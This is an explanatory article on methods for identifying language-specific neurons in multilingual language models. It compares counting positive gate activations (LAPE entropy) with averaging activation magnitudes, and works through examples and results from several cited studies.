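# Finding language-specific neurons in multilingual language models by the sign and by the size of their activations

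## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what does it mean for one to be active?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages to predict how a text continues. It uses the same learned numbers, called weights, for every language. Researchers have found small computing units in these models, called feed-forward neurons, whose values, or activations, differ markedly from one language to the next. Neurons that a selection rule assigns to one language or a few are called language-specific neurons. The label alone does not establish what a neuron does for the model. Some researchers select neurons by how often their activation is above zero in a language, others by how large it is on average, regardless of sign. The arithmetic of the feed-forward layer shows why this choice matters.

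### A layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary entry by comparing the total with that entry's stored vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

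In its plain form the feed-forward step consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function in between:

output = act(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the token's current vector. Multiplying it by W₁ gives a longer list of intermediate numbers, the activation function act changes each of them separately, and W₂ brings the list back to the original length. Each intermediate number belongs to one feed-forward neuron. Neuron i has its own input weights kᵢ (a column of W₁) and its own output vector vᵢ (a row of W₂), and the multiplication by W₂ amounts to a weighted sum:

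output = Σᵢ act(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Every neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that changes from token to token. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) measured the size of a neuron's contribution as the absolute value of that number times the length of the output vector. They looked at cases where a feed-forward layer lifted the model's eventual prediction to first place, and found that large contributions both raised and lowered the winning token's score. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the ten largest contributions gave that token scores ranging from −4.9 to 8.5, while the scores from ten random neurons stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

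A single neuron is not guaranteed to be a meaningful unit. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) adopts an argument from earlier work for treating it as one. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and the weights with them, would not change what the model computes, so no coordinate there is special. The intermediate numbers in the feed-forward layer can't be rotated this way because the activation function works on each one separately, and this favours features that line up with single neurons.

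The standing objection to studying individual neurons is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) narrows this objection by comparing neurons of Google's Gemma 3 4B with those of a transcoder, a learned stand-in for the layer, with units meant to be interpretable. The model's own neurons scored about as well as the transcoder's units on examples from the top of each neuron's activation range, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. A rule that counts every positive activation alike, however small, therefore probably includes the part of the range where a neuron's meaning is most mixed.

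### The gated layer and its three numbers

Most current models use a variant with a third matrix:

output = (act(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several such layers in T5, an encoder-decoder model, keeping the number of parameters equal. Log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) fell from 1.677 with the plain baseline to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, two versions that differ only in their activation function. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), while Gemma uses GEGLU.

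A gated neuron has three weight vectors, one for the gate, one for the second or "up" branch, and one for the output. On any token, three different numbers can pass for its activation:

- the gate input, g = x·w_gate;
- the gate activation, a = act(g);
- the gate-up product, z = a·u, where u = x·w_up is the value of the up branch.

The layer's output is again a sum over neurons, and the number that multiplies each output vector is now z:

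output = Σᵢ zᵢ w_out,ᵢ

For that reason *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes z as the "causally operative" signal, although it follows most earlier work in selecting neurons mainly by a. Shabalin and Piotrowski also use "activation" to mean z, while *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a paper on whether models can report their own internal states, takes a as the activation level. A statement about "negative activations" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whether it refers to a or z, because the two behave differently around zero.

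The value z can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that when the gate input is strongly positive, the up value can still be strongly positive or strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. They also note that reversing the signs of both w_up and w_out doesn't change the neuron's behavior.

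This is a problem for methods that count positive values of z. Suppose z is above zero on 90% of French tokens and 10% of all others. After the reversal, it is above zero on 10% of French tokens and 90% of the others, although the model computes the same thing. The sign of z is therefore partly an accident of training, while its absolute value is unaffected by the reversal. The gate activation a has no such symmetry, because reversing the gate weights changes what the neuron computes. This is consistent with measurements in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, where z was above zero about half the time and a only about a quarter of the time, pooled over neurons and seven languages.

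### What "above zero" means under ReLU, GELU and SiLU

How much a non-positive gate activation matters depends on the activation function. Three are in common use:

- ReLU(g) = max(0, g)
- GELU(g) = g·Φ(g), where Φ(g) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below g
- SiLU(g) = g·σ(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), also known as Swish, the function inside SwiGLU

All three functions multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1, the form used in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026). With ReLU, the factor jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero. With the other two, it rises smoothly and stays above 0, so the output keeps the sign of the input.

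| Gate input g | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | about −0.000000006 | −0.01 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. They noted the dip shown in the last column. As g decreases from zero, the function falls to about −0.28 near g = −1.28 and then rises back towards zero. Two different gate inputs can therefore give the same gate activation. For example, a gate input of about −0.23 or about −3.5 gives an activation of −0.1.

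In a plain ReLU network, "active" and "contributing" mean the same thing, because a neuron that is not above zero is exactly zero and its term drops out of the sum. For this reason, Voita and colleagues, who studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta, called the notion of activation trivial. They found that in some layers of the largest model they examined, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on their data. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) also called a neuron activated if its value was strictly positive, and found that on average only 3.0% of the values in a T5 model were non-zero. In an image model that normally uses GELU, they replaced GELU with ReLU so that they could measure sparsity by counting the non-zero values. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

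Research on language-specific neurons has kept the zero threshold from ReLU networks but applied it to networks with other activation functions. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as activated when its gate activation exceeds zero, citing Nair and Hinton's 2010 work on rectified units. The paper applies this rule to Meta's LLaMA-2, which has gated layers and between 352,000 and 2.29 million neurons depending on model size, and to BLOOM, which uses GELU. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls the focus on positive values a carryover from the ReLU era, and its experiments link negative gate inputs to grammar.

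In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron can contribute more on a token where the threshold counts it as inactive than on one where it counts as active. Suppose a neuron has a gate input of 0.3 and an up value of 0.5 on one token. Its gate activation is 0.17, so it counts as active, and it adds 0.09 times its output vector. On another token, suppose the gate input is −1 and the up value is 4. The gate activation is −0.27, so the neuron counts as inactive, but it subtracts 1.08 times its output vector, which is about twelve times as large in magnitude.

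The example is chosen to make the point, and the threshold is less arbitrary than it suggests. A SiLU gate activation never falls below about −0.28, while on the positive side it has no upper limit. For a given up value, the largest contributions come from positive gate inputs. What the threshold leaves out is a large number of smaller contributions, and whether those add up to something is an empirical matter. One indication comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who kept only the neurons with the largest absolute z on each token of Gemma 3 4B and discarded the rest. The model's predictions moved far from the original ones. A single linear correction, trained on what remained, brought them back closer than the transcoders did. The small contributions matter together, then, but much of their effect on the predictions can be made up from the large ones. (They sorted by z, so the discarded part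 also included neurons with positive but small gate activations.)

Under the sign criterion, a neuron is active on a token if its activation is above zero, and its score for a language is the share of that language's tokens on which it is active. Under the magnitude criterion, the absolute value of the activation measures how active the neuron is, and its score for a language is the average of those absolute values over that language's tokens.

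The magnitude criterion is similar to the measure of Geva and colleagues but leaves out the length of the output vector. This omission doesn't matter when comparing the same neuron across languages, because the length is the same in all of them and cancels in any ratio. The difference is more serious when the criterion uses the absolute value of a instead of z, because a neuron with a large gate activation and an up value near zero contributes almost nothing.

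### Response, necessity and control

To apply either criterion, a researcher runs text in several languages through the model, records the activations and compares them. This can show at most that a neuron responds to a language, meaning that its values on French text, for example, differ from its values on other text. Researchers studying language-specific neurons usually want to show more than this, and it is easy to confuse two stronger claims with this one.

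One claim is that the neuron is necessary, meaning that the model needs it for French. To test this, a researcher sets the neuron to zero (zero-ablation) or to its average over other languages (mean-patching) while the model runs, and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting French. The researcher also has to check predictions in the other languages, because disabling a neuron that the model uses for every language will also make its French predictions worse.

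The other is control, where setting the neuron to a chosen value during generation makes the model write French when it would otherwise have written another language. Researchers call this steering and measure it by the language of the output, not the quality of prediction.

None of the three guarantees another. A neuron may respond to French while other neurons carry the same information, so removing it has little effect. It may also respond strongly but have an output vector that hardly affects the next token. And a strong enough push along some direction of the residual stream can change the output language even if the model does not normally rely on that neuron.

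Neurons can respond selectively to English without being necessary for predicting English text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tested neurons chosen by LAPE, the score that Tang and colleagues built on the above-zero count. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching the neurons that LAPE assigned to English did not measurably worsen the prediction of English text. Yet LAPE's English neurons were part of a steering intervention that switched the output to English in 97% of cases on average. The intervention set these neurons, of which there were only 61, to their English averages, and the source language's neurons to their averages over other languages. Because the intervention changed both groups at once, the switch can't be attributed to the English neurons alone.

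## How does counting positive activations pick out language neurons?

The standard method that uses the sign criterion is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how unevenly a neuron's positive activations are spread across languages.

### The procedure step by step

1. Run text in several languages through the model, one language at a time. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
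2. For each neuron and each language k, compute the activation probability, pₖ: the share of tokens on which the gate activation is above zero.
3. Divide each of the neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1: p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares: LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ.
5. Set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, and discard every neuron that does not exceed it in at least one language.
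6. From the remaining neurons, keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the feed-forward neurons in the model.
7. Assign each of these to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

Tang and colleagues describe the threshold as a refinement after the 1% cut, but they probably applied it first, as described here. In LLaMA-2 70B, 1% of the neurons is about 22,900, and they report selecting about 23,000, so the threshold can't have removed many afterwards. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), who applied LAPE to newer models in *Language Arithmetics*, state that they filter first.

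The entropy is zero if all of a neuron's activity falls in one language. It reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them (about 1.10 nats for three languages and 1.95 for seven). Raising e to the power of the entropy makes it easier to interpret, because the result is roughly the number of languages over which the activity spreads.

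### An example with three languages

The four neurons below are invented. The last column uses 0.515, the threshold that Tang and colleagues obtained for LLaMA-2 70B.

| Neuron | French | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy (nats) | Above 0.515 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly French | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | French |
| Active in all three | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.10 | all three |
| Almost silent | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.51 | none |
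| Chinese and Japanese | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.84 | Chinese, Japanese |

For the mostly French neuron, the probabilities add up to 0.70. Dividing by this sum gives shares of 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. The French share contributes 0.13 to the entropy and the other two contribute 0.19 each, for a total of 0.51. Since e^0.51 is about 1.7, the neuron's activity is effectively spread over fewer than two languages. The neuron active in all three languages has shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.34, and its entropy of 1.098 is almost the maximum, 1.099.

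LAPE needs a threshold because the almost silent neuron gets the same score as the mostly French neuron. Its probabilities are one hundredth as large, but dividing by the sum removes this difference. On a million French tokens, the mostly French neuron would be active 600,000 times and the almost silent one 6,000 times. Without the threshold, neurons that hardly ever activate could fill much of the 1%.

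The threshold is the 95th percentile of the activation probabilities across all neurons and languages, so 95% of those probabilities lie below it. A neuron can qualify without being active on 95% of tokens; in LLaMA-2 70B, it only has to be active on a little more than half of the tokens in at least one language.

Later researchers have used far less text. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) kept the 95th percentile and the 1% but used only 30,000 words in each of 18 languages. If tokens were independent, 30,000 of them would be enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.6 percentage points. Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the real error is larger. Even so, the kind of text is probably a bigger concern than the amount, since a neuron that responds to the style of encyclopedias might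 activate differently on conversations.

### What LAPE selected in LLaMA-2

In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English. The other languages had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish) each.

The 1% rule fixes the total of about 23,000 neurons in advance, so that number is not a finding. LAPE would select the same number in a model with very little specialization, as long as enough neurons passed the threshold. The procedure can, however, show how the selected neurons divide among languages and layers.

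The seven counts add up to 34,527, an average of one and a half languages per selected neuron. So a "language-specific" neuron here can be selected for more than one language. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters common to both writing systems. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score but more cautiously calls the selected neurons "language-associated".

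Tang and colleagues speculated that English has so few neurons because a model's dominant language needs fewer of its own. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training text, and none of the other six languages made up more than 0.16%. Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for BLOOM, whose training text was much more balanced, allow a rough check. English, a third of BLOOM's training text, has 445 neurons, and Indonesian, at 1.4%, has 2,823, which fits the idea. But Vietnamese, at 3%, has only 551, fewer than Chinese, French or Spanish, each with at least four times as much text. A language's share of the training text is therefore not enough to predict its neuron count.

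### Where in the model the neurons are

Tang and colleagues described the distribution over LLaMA-2 70B's 80 layers as a skewed "U". The second layer alone had about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. (These layer totals count a neuron once for every language it belongs to.)

By the paper's counts, language neurons are spread very unevenly across layers. The second layer holds about a fifth of them, the last four layers together hold another fifth, and layers 48 to 76 hold about 45%. The counts in those middle-to-late layers form a broad peak around layer 60, mostly made up of French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons. Chinese and Japanese contribute little to this peak but have about twice as many neurons as those three languages in the last layer.

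To explain how the neuron counts vary across layers, Tang and colleagues ran translations of the same questions through the model and measured how similar their internal representations were at each layer. The similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked, and then fell towards the end, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They interpret this to mean that the early neurons help convert each language into a shared representation, and the late ones help convert it back into the words of a particular language. The correlation across layers fits this interpretation but doesn't establish what the neurons in either group do.

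Even in 2024, not every model had the early peak. The first nine of BLOOM's 30 layers contain five language-specific neurons in total, while the last layer has more than 1,800. Newer models are more like BLOOM than like LLaMA-2. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model family, using 21 languages. They found little language-specific activity in the first half of Llama-3.1, apart from modest peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. Most of its language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28, and the other models also peaked in later layers.

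Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that architecture or training data may explain the difference from LLaMA-2. Their comparison can't separate these two explanations, and they also used a different set of languages and took text from web pages as well as Wikipedia. The agreement among four models makes it unlikely that the late concentration is peculiar to one of them. The U shape is best treated as a finding about LLaMA-2 and some models of its time.

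The finding that English has few language-specific neurons has held up better. At the 1% setting, Gurgurov and colleagues found 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1, 32 in Mistral-Nemo, and 55 and 51 in the two Aya models. Tibetan had 1,492 in Llama-3.1, the most of any language.

### Fixed cut-offs

Under a simpler rule that doesn't use entropy, a neuron counts as specific to a language if it is active on nearly all of that language's tokens. Tang and colleagues adapted such a rule from Voita and colleagues' work on ReLU models and tested it with a cut-off of 95% of tokens.

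This rule's weakness is that it is applied to each language separately. A neuron that is active on 97% of tokens in all seven languages gets all seven labels, even though its activity doesn't distinguish between them, while a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in every other language gets none. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons this rule selected in LLaMA-2 7B, they saw no clear language-specific pattern of damage. Switching off the neurons selected by LAPE mainly damaged the intended language.

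Rahmanisa and colleagues used a related rule as a baseline. They called a neuron "language-activated" if its activation was above zero for every sentence in a language's dataset. This gave them a large set of neurons, with a lot of overlap between languages.

### Separating one language from several

LAPE's entropy favours neurons with a single language, and neurons that several languages share have to compete with them for places in the lowest 1%. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, argue that this misses neurons that matter for several languages but not for all. They changed the score to

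score = LAPE − λ · maxₖ pₖ

where maxₖ pₖ is the neuron's highest activation probability in any language and λ is a positive weight. As before, the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores are the ones to keep. The new term rewards a neuron for being very active somewhere, even if its activity is spread over more than one language.

The Chinese and Japanese neuron from the table has an entropy of 0.84 and a highest probability of 0.60. A weakly active French neuron with probabilities of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.37, so it ranks far ahead by entropy alone. With λ = 1.5, the French neuron scores 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07 and the Chinese and Japanese neuron scores 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06, so the shared neuron ranks first.

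But if λ exceeds about 1.8, even the neuron that is active in all three languages ranks above the weak French one. Zhang and colleagues therefore set λ automatically, at a value that keeps neurons common to all the languages out of the selection.

They then count the languages in which a neuron's activation probability exceeds the threshold, which is again the 95th percentile:

- one language: a language-specific neuron;
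- more than one but not all: a language-related neuron;
- all of them: a general neuron.

Under this scheme the Chinese and Japanese neuron is language-related, while Tang and colleagues would call it specific to both. The choice of definition has a large effect on the counts. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 language-specific neurons and the method of Zhang and colleagues selects only 1,814, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Counts of "language-specific neurons" from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same definition.

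Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ten languages in a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had adapted from Mistral for mathematics. They used answers to school maths problems instead of Wikipedia text. English had 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, compared with averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other languages.

They explain the shortage of English neurons differently from Tang and colleagues. They suggest that English has many neurons, but that nearly all the other languages use them too, because the model relies on English as an intermediary. The method then classes those neurons as general. If so, the low English count is due as much to the scoring rule as to the model. The two explanations are compatible, and the counts alone aren't enough to choose between them.

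Both classes of language neuron were most common in the early and late layers, while general neurons dominated in between. The early peak has therefore been found again since 2024, in a model descended from the first Mistral generation. General neurons were also most numerous in the last layer, which Zhang and colleagues think may be related to the vocabulary that all languages share.

They also repeated the selection with a second set of maths problems to check whether it depends on the text. 80.7% of the language-specific and 92.3% of the language-related neurons were the same. This suggests that the selection is fairly stable under small changes in the data, but it doesn't show how much the selection would change between, say, maths and news.

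### The score depends on which languages are compared

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages the researcher includes, so it can change even when the model does not. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Spanish tokens, 55% of Portuguese tokens, and 5% each of Chinese and Japanese tokens. Without Portuguese, the entropy is 0.51 and the neuron looks specific to Spanish. With Portuguese, the entropy rises to 0.97, and the neuron either counts as specific to both languages or is no longer in the lowest 1%.

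With only one language, each neuron's single share is 1, so every neuron has an entropy of zero. Tang and colleagues list as a limitation that there is then no absolute standard for whether a neuron is related to that language.

The choice of languages also matters because the 1% limit fixes the number of neurons selected. Adding languages divides the same number of neurons among more languages. It also changes the threshold, which is a percentile over all languages in the set.

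Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1, between two-thirds and three-quarters of each language's total. Tibetan, whose only relative among the 21 languages was Chinese, had more than three times as many neurons as either. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex scripts require dedicated neurons. Another possible reason is that a neuron active for Swedish is usually also active for Danish and Norwegian, which raises its entropy, while Tibetan has no close relative in the set to activate the same neurons.

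If this second reason is right, loosening the limit should add many neurons for closely related languages. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the limit from 1% to 5%, the Swedish count did grow more than sevenfold, from 420 to 3,089, while the Tibetan count grew less than fourfold and the Korean count less than threefold. But the Maltese count grew eightfold, even though the only close relative of Maltese in the set is Arabic, which uses a different script. A proper test would score the same model with and without the related languages.

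The low English count, at least, does not seem to depend on the particular set of languages used. Gurgurov and colleagues found the same number of English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* did with seven.

### Why a neuron that is always active cannot score as specific

An activation probability can't exceed 1, so the entropy of a neuron that is often active in every language can't be very low. Suppose there are seven languages and a neuron is active on at least half of the tokens in each. Its highest probability is then at most twice its lowest. The lowest entropy this allows is 1.89, which is 97% of the maximum, and it occurs when the probability is 1 in three languages and 0.5 in the other four. Such a neuron has practically no chance of being among the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

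LAPE also tends to miss neurons that identify a language by being inactive on it. If a neuron is never active on French but equally active on the other six languages, its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, which is 92% of the maximum. LAPE would therefore rank it close to neurons that don't distinguish between languages at all, even though its inactivity would make it an excellent detector of French.

When a neuron's activation is always positive, the score also doesn't reflect differences in its size. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses such a case to argue against activation probabilities. Suppose a neuron's gate activation stays near 3 on French text and near 0.2 on text in every other language. It is above zero on every token, so the neuron's activation probability is 1 in every language and its entropy is the highest possible, even though the activation is about fifteen times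 as large in French.

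## How does the average size of an activation pick out language neurons?

The neuron in the last example is easy to find by the average size of its activation. Its average for French is 3, which is 71% of the sum of its averages over the seven languages (3/(3 + 6 × 0.2)). A neuron that responded equally to all seven would have 14% in each. The magnitude criterion relies on such comparisons.

The argument for using the size of an activation, |z|, is that it scales the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. A gated neuron with output vector w_out adds z·w_out, which has length |z|·‖w_out‖. The sign of z affects only the direction of the contribution.

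The size of a neuron's activation is a better guide than its sign to how much the neuron adds, but it is measured within one layer. A long contribution vector doesn't always have a large effect on the prediction, since two neurons can cancel each other.

### From skipping neurons to describing their function

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) had already measured a neuron's activity by the size of its contribution in *ReLU² Wins*, where they aimed to save computation by skipping neurons that contribute almost nothing on a given token. LLaMA-2's SiLU rarely gives exact zeros, so they counted a neuron as active on a token if the length of its contribution vector exceeded a threshold.

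To choose the threshold, they measured what the layer would lose without the small contributions:

error = ‖sum of the dropped contributions‖ / ‖output of the layer‖

They then took the largest threshold that kept this error below a chosen limit. The numerator is the length of a sum, so small contributions that cancel each other add nothing to the error. In LLaMA-2 7B, dropping the smallest 70% of contributions gave an error of about 0.2 and lowered the average benchmark score by about 1%, while dropping 95% lowered the score by more than 5%.

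*ReLU² Wins* found that in ReLU models, many more neurons make a negligible contribution than have an activation of exactly zero. So a positive activation doesn't guarantee a noticeable contribution, even in the networks that the zero threshold came from. These results support using size to measure which neurons matter on a single token. They don't concern differences between languages, and benchmark scores are a coarse test, since a model can give the same answers with noticeably different probabilities.

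Some of the same researchers then used the idea to study what neurons do. In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described language models as collections of functional modules, which they called bricks. They found that feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct specialize by function.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, took their definition of activation from Xiao and colleagues. For a gated layer it is z, and their reason for using it is that a neuron with a small |z| can have only a limited effect on the output. They turn it into an indicator of function in three steps:

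1. For each neuron and each text sample, average |z| over the tokens.
2. For each neuron, compute the mean and standard deviation of these averages over all samples.
3. Subtract the mean from each average and divide by the standard deviation.

(Their printed formula subtracts the standard deviation instead of the mean. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes ordinary standardization.)

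A neuron whose averages have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 3 on a sample where its average is 0.35. A neuron with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 0.5 on a sample where its average is 4.5. Standardization stops neurons that are large on every text from dominating the comparison. It also removes the effect of the output vector's length, since multiplying all of a neuron's values by a constant leaves its scores unchanged.

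Yu and colleagues used these scores to sort neurons and text samples into matching groups, so that each group of neurons had high scores on its own group of samples. They used three Qwen2.5 models and 8,400 samples in seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation. To test the groups, they averaged the scores within each neuron group and trained a simple classifier to predict a sample's category from those averages. With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right for 82% of samples held out from training, compared with 79% for the best standard clustering method and about 14% for guessing.

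The check shows that the grouped magnitudes carry information about the kind of text. But all the clustering methods started from the same magnitudes, so comparing them tests the grouping algorithm, not the choice of size over sign. Yu and colleagues also did not change any neuron's value to see the effect on the model's output, so their evidence shows how neurons respond to text, not whether they are necessary for the output or control it.

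Language was not one of the seven categories, but when the researchers asked a language model to describe the highest-scoring samples for each group, it described one group's samples as mostly non-English text. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons of one such group were mainly in the early and late layers, with few in the middle. This resembles the pattern found with LAPE in LLaMA-2, although the group combines all non-English languages.

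### Selecting neurons by language share

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, use average size to assign neurons to particular languages. They compared four kinds of text, which they call domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and programming code. Their models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The procedure has five steps:

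1. Run 96 segments of 512 tokens from each domain through the model. This is about 49,000 tokens per domain, roughly one two-thousandth of what Tang and colleagues used for LAPE.
2. For each neuron and domain d, average |z| over the tokens to get M_d.
3. Divide by the sum over all domains to get the neuron's language share: share_d = M_d / Σⱼ Mⱼ.
4. Set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the largest average over all domains.
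5. For each domain, select the neurons with the highest shares until they make up 2% of all feed-forward neurons in the model.

Armstrong and colleagues record z, the input to the layer's last matrix, but they call it a "pre-activation", a name that more often means the gate input g.

The four neurons below are invented. The first five columns of numbers give average |z| and its sum.

| Neuron | English | Code | Spanish | Chinese | Sum | Chinese share |
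|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Chinese | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Large everywhere | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 33.0 | 0.27 |
| Spanish and Chinese | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.43 |
| Almost silent | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0090 | 0.0135 | 0.67 |

For the mostly Chinese neuron, the averages add up to 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.35, so its Chinese share is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 in each domain. The neuron that is large everywhere has an average on Chinese text ten times as high as the mostly Chinese neuron's, but its Chinese share is only 0.27 because its averages on other text are nearly as large.

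Step 4 excludes the most extreme neurons of this second kind. Armstrong and colleagues do this because removing those neurons from the model harms it in every domain, which would make the damage in any one domain look larger than it is. No step excludes the neurons with the smallest activations. The almost silent neuron has the same share as the mostly Chinese one, so it ranks equally high, whereas LAPE's threshold would exclude a neuron that is hardly ever active. Including such neurons probably makes the method look weaker than it is, because they take up places in the 2% and removing them changes almost nothing.

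The language share and the standardized score of Yu and colleagues both remove a neuron's overall scale, but they can disagree about a neuron whose average activation varies little. The standardized score measures how unusual a value is for that neuron, while the share measures how much larger it is than in the other domains. If the average stays near 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a sample where it reaches 1.03 gets a standardized score of 3, but the share barely changes because the activation has grown by only 3%.

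### What the 0.60 cut shows

Armstrong and colleagues say a neuron strongly prefers a domain if its share in that domain exceeds 0.60. With four domains, the neuron's average in that domain must be more than 4.5 times the mean of its averages in the other three. With seven languages, it would have to be more than nine times the mean of the other six, so the same cutoff is stricter when a study compares more categories. A neuron with equal averages in two domains can't pass, because neither share can exceed 0.5.

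The share of neurons that passed the cutoff was 1.14% in Qwen2.5, 0.65% in Llama-3.2 and 0.84% in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the measurement with four academic subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed. The 99th percentile of the highest shares was at most 0.388, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's internal representations more than 85% of the time.

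They attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese, Spanish, English and code use largely different tokens, so learning from one of them mostly changes neurons that the others don't rely on. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar. The results fit this account, but the experiments didn't vary the training text, so they can't confirm it.

Averaging over tokens may also explain part of the difference. A neuron might have a |z| of 2.0 on biomedical terms and 0.1 on all other tokens. If 5% of the tokens in biomedical questions are such terms, its average there is 0.195, compared with 0.1 in each of the other three subjects. Its share is 0.195/0.495, or 0.39, well below the cutoff of 0.60, although it responds twenty times as strongly to biomedical terms. In Chinese text, nearly every token is recognizably Chinese, so a neuron that responds to Chinese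 could average 2.0 there and 0.1 in each other language, which gives a share of 0.87. Finding no subject neurons above the cutoff therefore doesn't rule out neurons that specialize in a subject's vocabulary.

### How the selected sets differ from the cut

Armstrong and colleagues use the 0.60 cut only to describe the models. The neurons they switch off are the top 2% for each domain, about 8% of each model in total. Even if every neuron above 0.60 were selected, those neurons would make up only 14% of the selected set in Qwen2.5, 8% in Llama-3.2 and 11% in Mistral, so most selected neurons have a weaker preference than the cut requires. Switching off a domain's whole set still damaged mainly that domain, though removing the code neurons also lowered scores on arithmetic problems.

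Every domain gets the same 2%, so the size of a set doesn't depend on the language. This procedure therefore can't test LAPE's finding that English has fewer language-specific neurons than Chinese. The published percentages above 0.60 could in principle help, but they combine all four domains.

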